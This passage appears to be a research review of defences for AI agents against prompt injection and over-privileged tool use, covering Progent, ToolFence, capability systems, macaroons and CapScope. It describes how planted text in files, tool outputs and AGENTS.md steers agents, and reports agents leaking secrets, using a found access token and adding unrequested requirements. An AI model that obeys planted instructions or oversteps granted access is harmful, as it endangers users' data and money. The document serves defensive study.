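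Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its needless use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested one such training method on two small models. It greatly reduced their harmful behaviour on a standard safety test, but such tool use fell only from 69% to 63% on one model and rose from 50% to 61% on the other.

The models in that test had to infer each tool's privilege from its description. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested the effect of stating it outright. In October 2026 they ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. The first added nothing, and the second added an instruction to prefer the least privilege. The third labelled every tool as read, write or administer, with a cost from 1 to 10, and the fourth combined these labels with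 the instruction. The fifth was a control that labelled the tools with irrelevant response times. Each low-privilege tool failed on its first call and worked on its second, so no scenario required a high-privilege tool.

Labels reduced early use of powerful tools, before the model had tried every weaker one, by up to 19.3 percentage points. That largest drop came from Qwen3.5-397B:

| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
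|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The drop in the first column overstates how much the labels helped, because they mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one scenario, the task was to publish an article. With nothing added, the model tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked.

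The labels didn't have to be precise. In tests of two smaller models on 100 of the scenarios, a plain "low", "medium" or "high" worked at least as well as the full label, though the samples were too small to establish a difference. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers removed only part of the benefit.

Caution also left many scenarios unfinished. With nothing added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it finished just 20% of all scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

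Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement and can't replace it. A general ban on the powerful tools would not have blocked any jobs here, because the ordinary tools could do them all. In a real company, some jobs need an administrator's tool, and the ban would block those.

Agents can also spread private data without choosing a powerful tool or being attacked. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks. When a task asked for a summary, report or script that didn't need the secrets, the agents still copied them across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. Secrets leaked most when agents copied from a browser page into local storage.

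Every server in this test was trustworthy, so the Rule of Two would have let the agents both read private data and write elsewhere. Permissions on single tools wouldn't have helped either, because the tasks needed both. Li and colleagues also tried software that checked for the secrets whenever an agent wrote something. In 39 paired runs of one model on the browser route, the check cut the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear effect on how many tasks the agent finished.

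### Written instructions and enforced limits

The easiest general rule to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Li and colleagues found that a brief privacy reminder reduced the copying of secrets from 24.3% to 19.6% of runs on GPT-5.4 and had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Detailed instructions with examples worked better, but how well depended on the model. The rate fell to 1.9% on GPT-5.4 and 12.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but was still 26.9% on MiniMax-M2.7. These figures include tasks that required copying the secrets.

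Under OpenAI's security guidance for businesses, policy controls must also remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare written rules with enforced ones. Programmers often put a file of standing rules in a repository for coding agents to read. Dhuri wrote a 278-word file of this kind, added a rule for each boundary under test, and turned off the agents' own permission prompts. In some runs, a gate between the agent and a simulated service blocked forbidden requests, using a filter with no language model in it.

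Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked all of them. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file that contained none of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of those.

These counts are too small to show whether the file changed behaviour. In the tests of requests to the service, a scripting error also sent every run through the gate, with or without the rules file, so Dhuri couldn't measure what would have happened without the gate. There was one hint that the file mattered. An agent running on a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file. With the file, it tried this in one of five runs, and the gate stopped it.

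Two rules in the file also conflicted unexpectedly. One was to make any request that might be repeated safe to repeat, and the other was to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied the first rule so strictly that it added a requirement nobody had requested. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. So even a one-page policy can contain a conflict that its author doesn't notice, and different agents may resolve it differently.

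The gate enforced its limits no matter which agent was running, but only because Dhuri had listed the forbidden requests in advance. Dhuri notes that the gate gives no protection at boundaries a team can't list.

### Attacks that resemble the task

Coarse limits may block little ordinary work. *Sapien* (2026) compares policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents do their tasks and whether they resist prompt injection. A coarse allowlist reduced the number of completed tasks by 0 to 2 out of 97, depending on the model, while the paper's finer rules reduced it by 1 to 5. Both kinds of policy were written for the particular task, so the results are weaker evidence about a single allowlist that has to serve every task. The finer rules did better than the allowlist on a second benchmark of 20 tasks that are harder to compare, so more detailed rules don't always block more work.

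Coarse limits most clearly miss attacks that use the same type of action as the task. If a user asks an agent to pay the rent, a rule that allows payments will also allow one to an attacker's account, unless it checks the recipient. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that limits the authority an agent passes on to others. In its AgentDojo tests, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, and in 14 of them the harmful action was the same type as the legitimate one. The system stopped every attempt to send data out, but it also reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval.

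## How much protection do rules on individual tools and arguments add?

As the rent example shows, permission to use a payment tool means little until a rule also limits the recipient and the amount.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) counted how many AgentDojo attacks exploit this gap. For each of the benchmark's 629 pairs of a user task and an attack, they compared the tool calls that the two require. In 524 pairs, the attack needs at least one tool that the task doesn't. In 85 pairs (14%), it needs no extra tool and only changes an argument, such as the recipient or the file. They couldn't classify the other 20. Banking has the most of these argument attacks (42 of its 144 pairs), because an assistant that pays bills already has the tool an attacker needs to steal money.

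So even a perfect list of allowed tools for each task would fail to block 85 attacks. An attacker who knew about the list would presumably use only attacks like those.

### How Progent checks a call

Progent is a system for writing and enforcing rules on tool-call arguments. It appeared in 2025, and its developers revised it in May 2026. Other groups have rerun it, so its results are easier to judge than most.

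Each rule has four parts: whether it allows or forbids, the tool it applies to, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for calls it blocks. For the rent, a rule might look like this:

> Allow `send_money` when the recipient is the landlord's account and the amount is at most 900.

Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text. Before each call, a small program collects the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules. If none matches, it refuses the call. The fallback for a blocked call can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying something else. The developers used the error message in their tests because it lets the agent continue the user's task after a blocked attack.

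A language model writes the rules for each task. At the start it sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't influence it. The developers instruct it to remove irrelevant tools, and to restrict an argument only if the request explicitly gives information about it. If the request includes the landlord's account number, the model therefore limits the recipient to that account, but if the request is "pay the bill, like last month", it doesn't limit the recipient at all.

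### Narrowing and expansion

Some tasks need permissions that nobody could have predicted from the request, so the model can also propose changes to the policy while the agent works. This is risky because the new information may include planted text. In Progent, the model first decides, without seeing the result of the latest call, whether an update could be useful, and only then reads the result and proposes a new policy.

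Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), which includes the case where nothing changes. Any other update is an expansion, even one that removes twenty permissions and adds one.

Progent compares the two sets with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Checking every call is impossible because an argument such as a web address has practically endless possible values. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If the payment limit rises from 100 to 200, a payment of 150 is such a call, so the update is an expansion. The solver can prove that no such call exists if the limit falls from 100 to 50.

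Changes that narrow the set of allowed calls take effect immediately, while changes that expand it need approval. The developers call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set can't grow between approvals.

The running example is a task that moves from email to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The initial policy lacks tools the task needs, so the model proposes a second policy that adds them. Because this expands the agent's permissions, it needs approval before it takes effect. The third policy limits the Slack recipient to Alice, which narrows the permissions and so takes effect automatically. At the fourth step, the agent tries to call `send_email`, which the policy doesn't allow, and gets an error message. It finishes the user's task at the fifth step.

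The guarantee is limited because allowing fewer calls isn't always safer. Suppose the initial policy allows payments to anyone. Text planted by an attacker might cause the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. The solver would correctly classify this change as a narrowing, and the change would take effect without anyone's approval.

Progent can be set to refuse every expansion of an agent's permissions, accept every one, follow preset rules for each tool, or ask a person. About 6% of updates needed approval. In the main tests, Progent's developers accepted every expansion to imitate a user who approves everything. Monotonic confinement has no effect under that setting, so the results mostly show how well the model writes policies.

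### What happened in the tests

The developers tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent and five ways of wording the planted text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. The attack success rate, the share of attempted injections whose harmful action the agent carries out, fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB and from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, or from about 250 successful attacks to about 6. The initial policy alone, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With no attack present, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it.

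Earlier tests by the same developers covered more models. When GPT-4o wrote the policies, the attack success rate fell from 34.2% to 3.5% for an agent running on o3-mini, and from 7.2% to 1.0% for one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these models is recent. The Claude result suggests that the same rules prevent fewer attacks when the model already resists most attacks.

The model that writes the policy matters more. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote it for the banking tasks, 2.1% of attacks succeeded with policy updates switched off and 31.9% with them on. The developers think that weaker models rely on the wrong information when they update a policy, or follow planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools. With GPT-4o, attack success in banking rose from 2.8% to 12.5% when the planted text also told the model to update the policy and permit the tools, though the average over all tasks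 rose only from 2.2% to 4.0%.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, reran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step to try to fool the model that updates the policy. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the rate may be low partly because the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey.

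This protection reduced the small model's performance much more. Under attack, it completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the developers' own timings with GPT-4o, writing and updating the policy accounted for almost all the added time. An average task took 13.25 seconds, of which the agent used 4.5, writing the initial policy 1.55, and updating it 7.2. Checking the calls took 0.002 seconds.

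Benchmark tasks are also more clearly defined than real ones. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on more open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Undefended agents complete between 10% and 72% of them, depending on the model. Narisetty and colleagues note that a retest of Progent on this benchmark found problems with how it assigns policies and with needless blocking.

### Choosing whole tools

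Progent fits the policy to each task and also limits tool arguments. `tool_filter`, a simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo, only fits the policy to the task. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's task and picks the tools the task needs, and the agent never sees the rest. This rule is fine-grained on tools and tasks but coarse on arguments.

Progent's developers compared the two in their earlier tests, with GPT-4o throughout:

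| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| `tool_filter` | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent, initial policy only | 70.1% | 57.2% | 3.8% |
| Progent with updates | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

The filter that picks tools for each task accounts for about five-sixths of the total drop in attack success. Progent then stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the filter. The difference was largest in banking, where 15.3% of attacks succeeded against the filter and 2.8% against Progent. This fits the count by Li, Cao and Xiao, in which banking has the most attacks that reuse the task's own tools.

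The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of argument limits, because the developers also allowed common read-only tools for every task so that the agent could look things up, and the filter had no such exception. Updates also raised the share of tasks the Slack agent completed when nobody was attacking from 61.9% to 90.5%, because some of the tools it needed weren't apparent from the request.

It is also unclear how much the filter reduces task completion. In the table, it lowers completion by 13 points. But *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs, on 76 tasks and with an older version of GPT-4o, and finds no loss. The agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter and 2.0% with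 the paper's own finer-grained audit, though the paper doesn't claim that its audit is better. Its method couldn't show whether an agent would respond to a refusal by finding a way around the block or another way to finish the task.

### Does the gain recur in ToolFence?

ToolFence is a second design that checks arguments. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. Each entry specifies a tool, a maximum number of uses and where each sensitive argument must come from. For example, a recipient might have to appear in the request or in the output of a particular tool, such as the one that opened the bill. Arguments that don't affect security can take any value.

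In the developers' example, the user authorises one payment of $100 to BillPay, and planted text proposes a $100 payment to Mallory. The tool and amount match, but the recipient doesn't, so ToolFence blocks the call. A second payment to BillPay would also fail, because the first one used up the allowance. If the agent needs an action that isn't on the authorised list, a separate model reviews the request and can add the action.

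Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. Besides AgentDojo and ASB, they used MCPTox, which puts malicious instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many records that the agent reads during a long task. The table gives attack success for Qwen3-max and, in brackets, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | Tool filter | ToolFence |
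|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% (66.3%) | 1.5% (48.3%) | 0.0% (64.3%) |
| ASB | 40.2% (71.5%) | 15.2% (50.1%) | 4.2% (67.2%) |
| MCPTox | 38.1% (67.2%) | 10.1% (49.2%) | 6.1% (65.4%) |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% (62.4%) | 40.4% (45.3%) | 29.4% (61.1%) |

As in Progent's results, choosing tools for the task prevents most of the attacks, and the finer system prevents some of the rest while completing more tasks. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models. The filter may have done poorly at completing tasks partly because Li and colleagues had to change how it started the agent to make it work with their software.

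Tests that removed parts of ToolFence one at a time isolate the effect of the argument checks better than a comparison between systems does. With Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 5.1% succeeded against the full system. Without the argument checks, 24.0% succeeded, and the agent completed 45.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system. In this test, the argument checks therefore supplied nearly half of the protection and barely reduced task completion. Removing the model that reviews missing actions hardly changed attack success but lowered task completion to 35.8%.

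Other limits matter besides recipient and amount. In a separate test, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised actions and added one condition at a time. Checking only the tool let through 89% of them. Also checking where the arguments came from reduced this to 81%, checking that the action came at the right stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 1.8%. These reductions are a poor guide to real attacks, because the researchers deliberately included many actions at the wrong stage and many repeats. But the test does show that a second payment can be wrong even when the recipient and amount are right.

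### Finer rules or rules fitted to the task?

A rule can limit a tool's arguments without being rewritten for every task. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a fixed set of three rules that software had derived from a written policy. The main rule allows payments only to people the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. The other two cover passwords and changes the user didn't request.

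All the defences in the comparison ran with the same open model, Gemma-4-26B. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. The tool filter, which selects tools to suit the task but doesn't restrict their arguments, reduced this to 11.8%. Progent, which also restricts arguments, reduced it to 5.6%, and the fixed rules reduced it to zero.

Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent occurred in two tasks: "pay the bill, like last month", and a request to pay a bill stored in a named file. Neither request contains an account number, so Progent's model had no basis for restricting the recipient, and Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. The fixed rule, which doesn't depend on how the user words the request, blocked every attempt to pay the attacker in these tasks. It also blocked the legitimate payment for the stored bill, because that account number appeared only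 in the file.

When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.2% of tasks without a defence, 70.8% with the fixed rules and 62.5% with Progent. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the fixed rules and Progent could be due to chance. Progent would probably have done better with a stronger model writing its policies. Banking suits fixed rules unusually well, since seven of its nine attack goals depend on who receives the money. On AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, up to 3.6% of attacks succeeded against rules of this kind.

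Still, the result separates two gains that Progent's headline figures combine. Fitting the set of tools to the task stops attacks that need a tool the task doesn't use. Limiting arguments stops attacks that rely only on the task's own tools, and one well-chosen limit can do this for many tasks. An overseer who can't maintain a separate policy for every task could still get much of the benefit from a few fixed rules about recipients.

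On ASB, where the attacker supplies their own tools, a coarse rule even stopped more attacks than the fitted ones. In the earlier tests, Progent's automatically written policies let 7.3% of attacks through. Most of these succeeded because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of the legitimate ones, and the developers doubt that a person could have told them apart either. When the developers wrote a policy by hand that allowed only trusted tools, no attack succeeded.

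### What argument rules can't stop

Some harmful calls satisfy every condition in the rules. In 8 of 288 attacks on the fixed banking rules, planted text told the agent to make a payment that mentioned the account number of someone the user had recently had dinner with. The agent paid that person, or in one case another known payee, and the rules allowed the payment because the recipient was in the transaction history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and $41,250 went to people the user knew but hadn't asked to pay. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a specific request for it, but haven't tested this.

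A similar weakness arises when an attacker influences the agent's choice between permitted options. If a user asks an agent to buy the best headphones, a seller can plant text that steers it towards the seller's own product, and the purchase is still of the kind the user authorised. Progent's developers say the system cannot prevent such attacks, or planted text that only distorts the agent's written answer.

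The user can also be the source of the bad value, and a check on where the value came from can't help in that case. All five unauthorised actions that passed every check in ToolFence's test came from one task, in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord".

ToolFence did worst against long attacks, as the AgentLAB figures show. When the attacker spreads instructions over several records, the harmful step can look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may approve it. The protection an argument rule gives depends on an accurate judgement of what the task needs.

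Argument rules also miss leaks that combine permitted calls, such as reading a private file and pasting it into a message to Alice. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks the values of arguments but doesn't track what data they came from. Progent's developers also tell the model not to add limits on the text of a message during updates. Those limits would break ordinary work, since nobody can specify the wording of an email in advance. An overseer has to add a rule on combinations of calls to block these leaks.

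Finally, rules don't apply to calls that bypass the checking program. Progent can run as a proxy, a relay between the agent and its outside tools, which requires no change to the agent's code. But calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy. Developers who control the agent's code can cover these calls by adding Progent to it, which takes a few lines, but an organisation that buys its agents often doesn't control their code.

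## Can authority be attached to each agent instead of a central rule list?

Progent, ToolFence and the fixed banking rules all keep their rules in a list, and a program checks each call against it. Capability-based security needs no such list. A program starts with no access, and whoever runs it gives it capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to act on it. The program can reach only the objects named by the capabilities it holds.

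According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run several programs at once. Each computation had its own list of capabilities. It could start a second computation and pass on some of its capabilities in a weaker form, such as the right to run a piece of code without the right to read it. This was useful for testing faulty programs, because they could damage only what they had received.

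### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT, in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To let it do this, the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

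The compiler had ambient authority, meaning it could use its permission just by naming a file. It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but could not specify to the operating system which to use.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when its programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The general rule for opening files also kept growing, and it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote it down. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

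With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT from the start, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it another for the output file. The compiler would write each kind of output through the matching capability and never handle file names. A user who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes a Unix version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

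Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain the fix as combining designation, which means specifying the object to act on, with the authority to act on it. When the two are separate, a program can use one party's permission to act on an object that another party named. This also happened with the GitHub assistant, where a stranger's text specified what to read and the developer's token provided the authority to read it.

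Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee safety, because a program must still use each capability for its intended purpose. Hardy's compiler would do this because its code fixes which output goes where. A language model chooses again at every step, and everything it has read can influence the choice, so a model that holds two capabilities can still confuse them. It is therefore very important that an agent hold few capabilities when it reads untrusted text.

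### Passing on less

An access control list belongs to a resource and names the users who may reach it, while a capability list belongs to a user or program and names the resources it may reach. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different. Many people have treated them as equivalent because both seem to record the same table, a view that Miller and colleagues had earlier called a myth.

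Somebody has to keep the names on an access control list up to date, which is hard if programs come and go. Miller and colleagues argue that this pushes these systems towards coarse, stable identities, such as user accounts, so that everything a user runs gets the same authority. In a capability system, each running program can have its own authority, because whoever starts the program gives it that authority. An administrator would find it very hard to list helper agents in advance if they exist for only a few minutes.

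Passing on less authority than one holds is called attenuation. As with a narrowing in Progent, a derived capability can allow only calls that the original allowed. The same limit applies to any capability derived from that one, so no chain of helpers can exceed the first grant.

Three agents with four providers gave 24,000 combinations of agent, tool and resource for a central policy to cover. Delegation removes the need to maintain that complete table. For example, an agent that uses a helper to summarise one repository's issues passes on two read-only capabilities, which disappear when the helper finishes. Someone must still decide what each helper gets, and when the delegating agent is a language model, it may decide badly.

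### Macaroons

Web services usually grant access through tokens, which anyone who obtains a copy can use. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on. Each restriction is called a caveat, and a request made with the token must satisfy all its caveats.

In their main example, a forum keeps its data with a separate storage service and wants to show one item to a user called Bob. Three parties add caveats:

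| Added by | Caveats |
|---|---|
| Storage service | Blocks 100 to 500, reading or writing, until 8 May |
| Forum | Block 235, reading only, and the user must be logged in as Bob |
| Login service | One network address, until 9 am on 1 May |

Each party adds only what it knows about. The storage service doesn't learn that the user is Bob, and it needs no relationship with the login service. The final permission is very fine-grained, even though no administrator wrote it in advance.

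The caveats are secure because each one changes the token's signature. The storage service has a secret key *K*, and MAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can forge without the key. For a token with identifier *id* and caveats *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the signatures are

> *s*₀ = MAC(*K*, *id*) and *s*ᵢ = MAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature, *s*ₙ. A holder can add a caveat by using *s*ₙ as the key for the next step. Removing the last caveat would require *s*ₙ₋₁, which nobody can work out from *s*ₙ. The service has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with *s*ₙ. A macaroon with an extra caveat can't be broader than the original, so it doesn't need the solver that Progent uses to show that a new policy is narrower than the old one.

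The holder of a macaroon can add caveats without contacting the service, and doing so took about 55 microseconds in the researchers' Python version. *CAPMAS* (2026) applies this method to agents. Before an agent delegates a subtask, it copies its own macaroon and adds the subtask, the target and any restrictions to the copy.

A macaroon is a string of text, so an attacker who can influence the agent might get it to copy the macaroon anywhere text can go, including into a public GitHub issue. By contrast, in the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so an overseer can seal off a group of programs. Caveats on time and network address limit the damage from a leaked macaroon, but it is safer to store the macaroon where the model can't read it.

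### What existing programs needed

Few organisations could replace their software with a system built entirely on capabilities. Watson, Anderson and colleagues therefore added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, in *Capsicum* (2010). Unix programs already refer to an open file by a number called a file descriptor, which a program can pass to another program but can't forge. Capsicum attaches a set of rights to the descriptor, chosen from about 60. A program opens what it needs and then enters "capability mode", in which it can't look anything up by a system-wide name such as a full file path. Neither it nor any program it starts can leave this mode.

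The work this took varied greatly. For `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, two new lines of code were enough to enter capability mode. An inspection then showed that the program could still read the user's keystrokes, so the researchers added a few more lines to remove that right. The program also could no longer look up internet addresses, because a library didn't try to open its settings file until the first lookup, after the program had given up the right to open it. The researchers solved this by sending the lookups to another program.

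The compression program `gzip` needed 409 new lines, about 16% of its size, because the researchers had to split it in two. They initially forgot to pass the user's chosen compression level to the isolated half, which made the new version seem faster than the old one. Google's Chromium browser, with 4.3 million lines, needed only about 100 new lines because its developers had already divided it into processes that send each other messages.

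Watson and colleagues say the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches is that they are difficult to program. Developers have to find a sensible place to divide each program, and hidden dependencies then cause failures. An agent that delegates to helpers should be easier to adapt because its work is already divided, much as Chromium's was.

### CapScope

CapScope gives each helper agent its own permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev built it on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, and describe it in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026).

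In their example, a developer asks for a repair to some failing login tests. The agent in charge (the orchestrator) has one helper run the tests (the runner) and another edit the code (the patcher). An attacker has altered a test file to print an official-looking note that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in `src/auth/keys.py`. With that key in place, the attacker could forge logins. A single policy for the whole task would allow this edit, because it looks ordinary and the repair requires changes to source files.

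In CapScope, a language model predicts what the task will need before any agent reads a file. The model sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and fixes it as a ceiling that no grant to a helper may exceed. CapScope can also let a person approve another capability later, even one outside the ceiling, but the researchers switched this off for their tests.

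When the orchestrator delegates a task to a helper, it requests permissions for that helper. The software grants those within the ceiling and drops the rest. In the example, the ceiling allows reading the project, writing to source files and running two checking programs. The runner gets permission to read the tests and run one of those programs, `pytest`. The software then checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it. If the runner obeys the note and tries to write the key, the software blocks the call. The patcher can still make the repair.

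The orchestrator departs from strict attenuation because it can give a helper any permission within the ceiling, including write permission, even when its own calls are limited to reading.

Bouras and colleagues tested the system on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted text in five places: a README file, an `AGENTS.md` instruction file that the agent loads automatically, a file of reusable prompts, a code comment, and the test output. The text asked for a plausible action that the repair didn't need, such as running a script in the project. The action left a marker on disk, so the researchers could see whether it had happened. They compared four permission schemes and ran each combination of project, location and scheme three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per scheme. Every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same four agents, including one that verified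 the repair.

| Permission scheme | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as access to stored keys and commands that delete whole folders, while the attacks used ordinary actions. A policy for each task reduced successful attacks more. CapScope, which also divided the permissions between agents, reduced them the most and completed just as many repairs. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the software stopped all but three of those attempts.

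All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which the orchestrator reads. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can get through if a grant is wider than its subtask needs, or if planted text influences how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the helper receives the permission the attacker wants. Planted text still can't raise the ceiling on the authority the orchestrator divides up.

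Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out a write permission that the task needed. In another two, the runner proposed the right edit but it never reached the patcher. The other three had working code at the end but ran out of time. Agents probably spent much of the extra time repeating forbidden calls, which a person watching could have stopped. Such repeats happened in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack.

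These were small repairs with one model. The ceiling for a large job would be harder to predict from a request and a list of file names, so a system like this would probably block more legitimate work or ask for more approvals.

Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not an object-capability system, the kind that Miller and colleagues defend. The model still names a file or command in text, and the software looks it up in the agent's table. CapScope therefore has to interpret names correctly, for example by following links between folders and splitting a combined command into its parts. A mistake could let a forbidden call through. Hardy's repair does not need this step because the compiler never handles names.

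### Auditing and revocation

An overseer can find out who can read the customer table by checking its access control list. With capabilities, that information is spread among all the holders. Macaroons make it even harder to find, because a holder can make a restricted copy and pass it on without informing the service.

It is easier to find out what one program can do. Watson and colleagues extended a FreeBSD command to list every permission a running program holds. The command showed, for example, that the program that obtains a computer's network address could still write arbitrary messages to the system log. However, they concede that Capsicum has no separate policy to analyse, because the permissions are part of each program's code.

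With attenuation, each grant can only narrow the one before it, so an overseer who reads the first grant knows the most that any later holder could do without reading the rest. Under CapScope, one ceiling limits all four agents. This check is coarse and wouldn't reveal that the runner had received a permission meant for the patcher.

Critics have also claimed that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues answer with a method that Redell described in 1974. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she gives him a capability to a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages to Carol. When Alice turns off the forwarder, Bob's capability and any copies he gave to others stop working. But Alice has to set up the forwarder before she grants access.

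A macaroon can expire within seconds, but this could interrupt a long task. It can instead carry a caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service, but then every agent depends on a central service again. CAPMAS also relies on a central verifier. Each provider pauses a request and forwards the macaroon to that verifier. This also gives an overseer one place to record who used what.

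### Providers that accept only broad tokens

An agent can't narrow a token unless the provider checks the restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues found in 2014 that web services relied almost entirely on tokens that grant unconditional authority to whoever holds them. Macaroons can carry the usual OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry, as caveats, but Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

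An organisation can instead put a broker between its agents and the provider. The broker keeps the broad token and accepts narrower permissions from each agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker for authority that agents pass to one another. In the paper's tests, the broker confined a hijacked agent to its delegated task and added only microseconds to each check.

As with Progent's proxy, the fine-grained limits apply only to calls that go through the broker, and someone still has to translate between the providers' permission systems. Anyone who broke into the broker would also get every broad token it holds.

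### Misuse of granted authority

Capabilities can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it legitimately holds. In the CapScope tests, every attack required access that the repair didn't need. An attacker could instead tell the patcher to add a flaw to the file it is repairing, which it has permission to change. Bouras and colleagues also warn that `pytest` runs whatever code the project contains, and that search commands such as `grep` can read files outside an agent's permitted folders. They recommend using a sandbox as well as capabilities.

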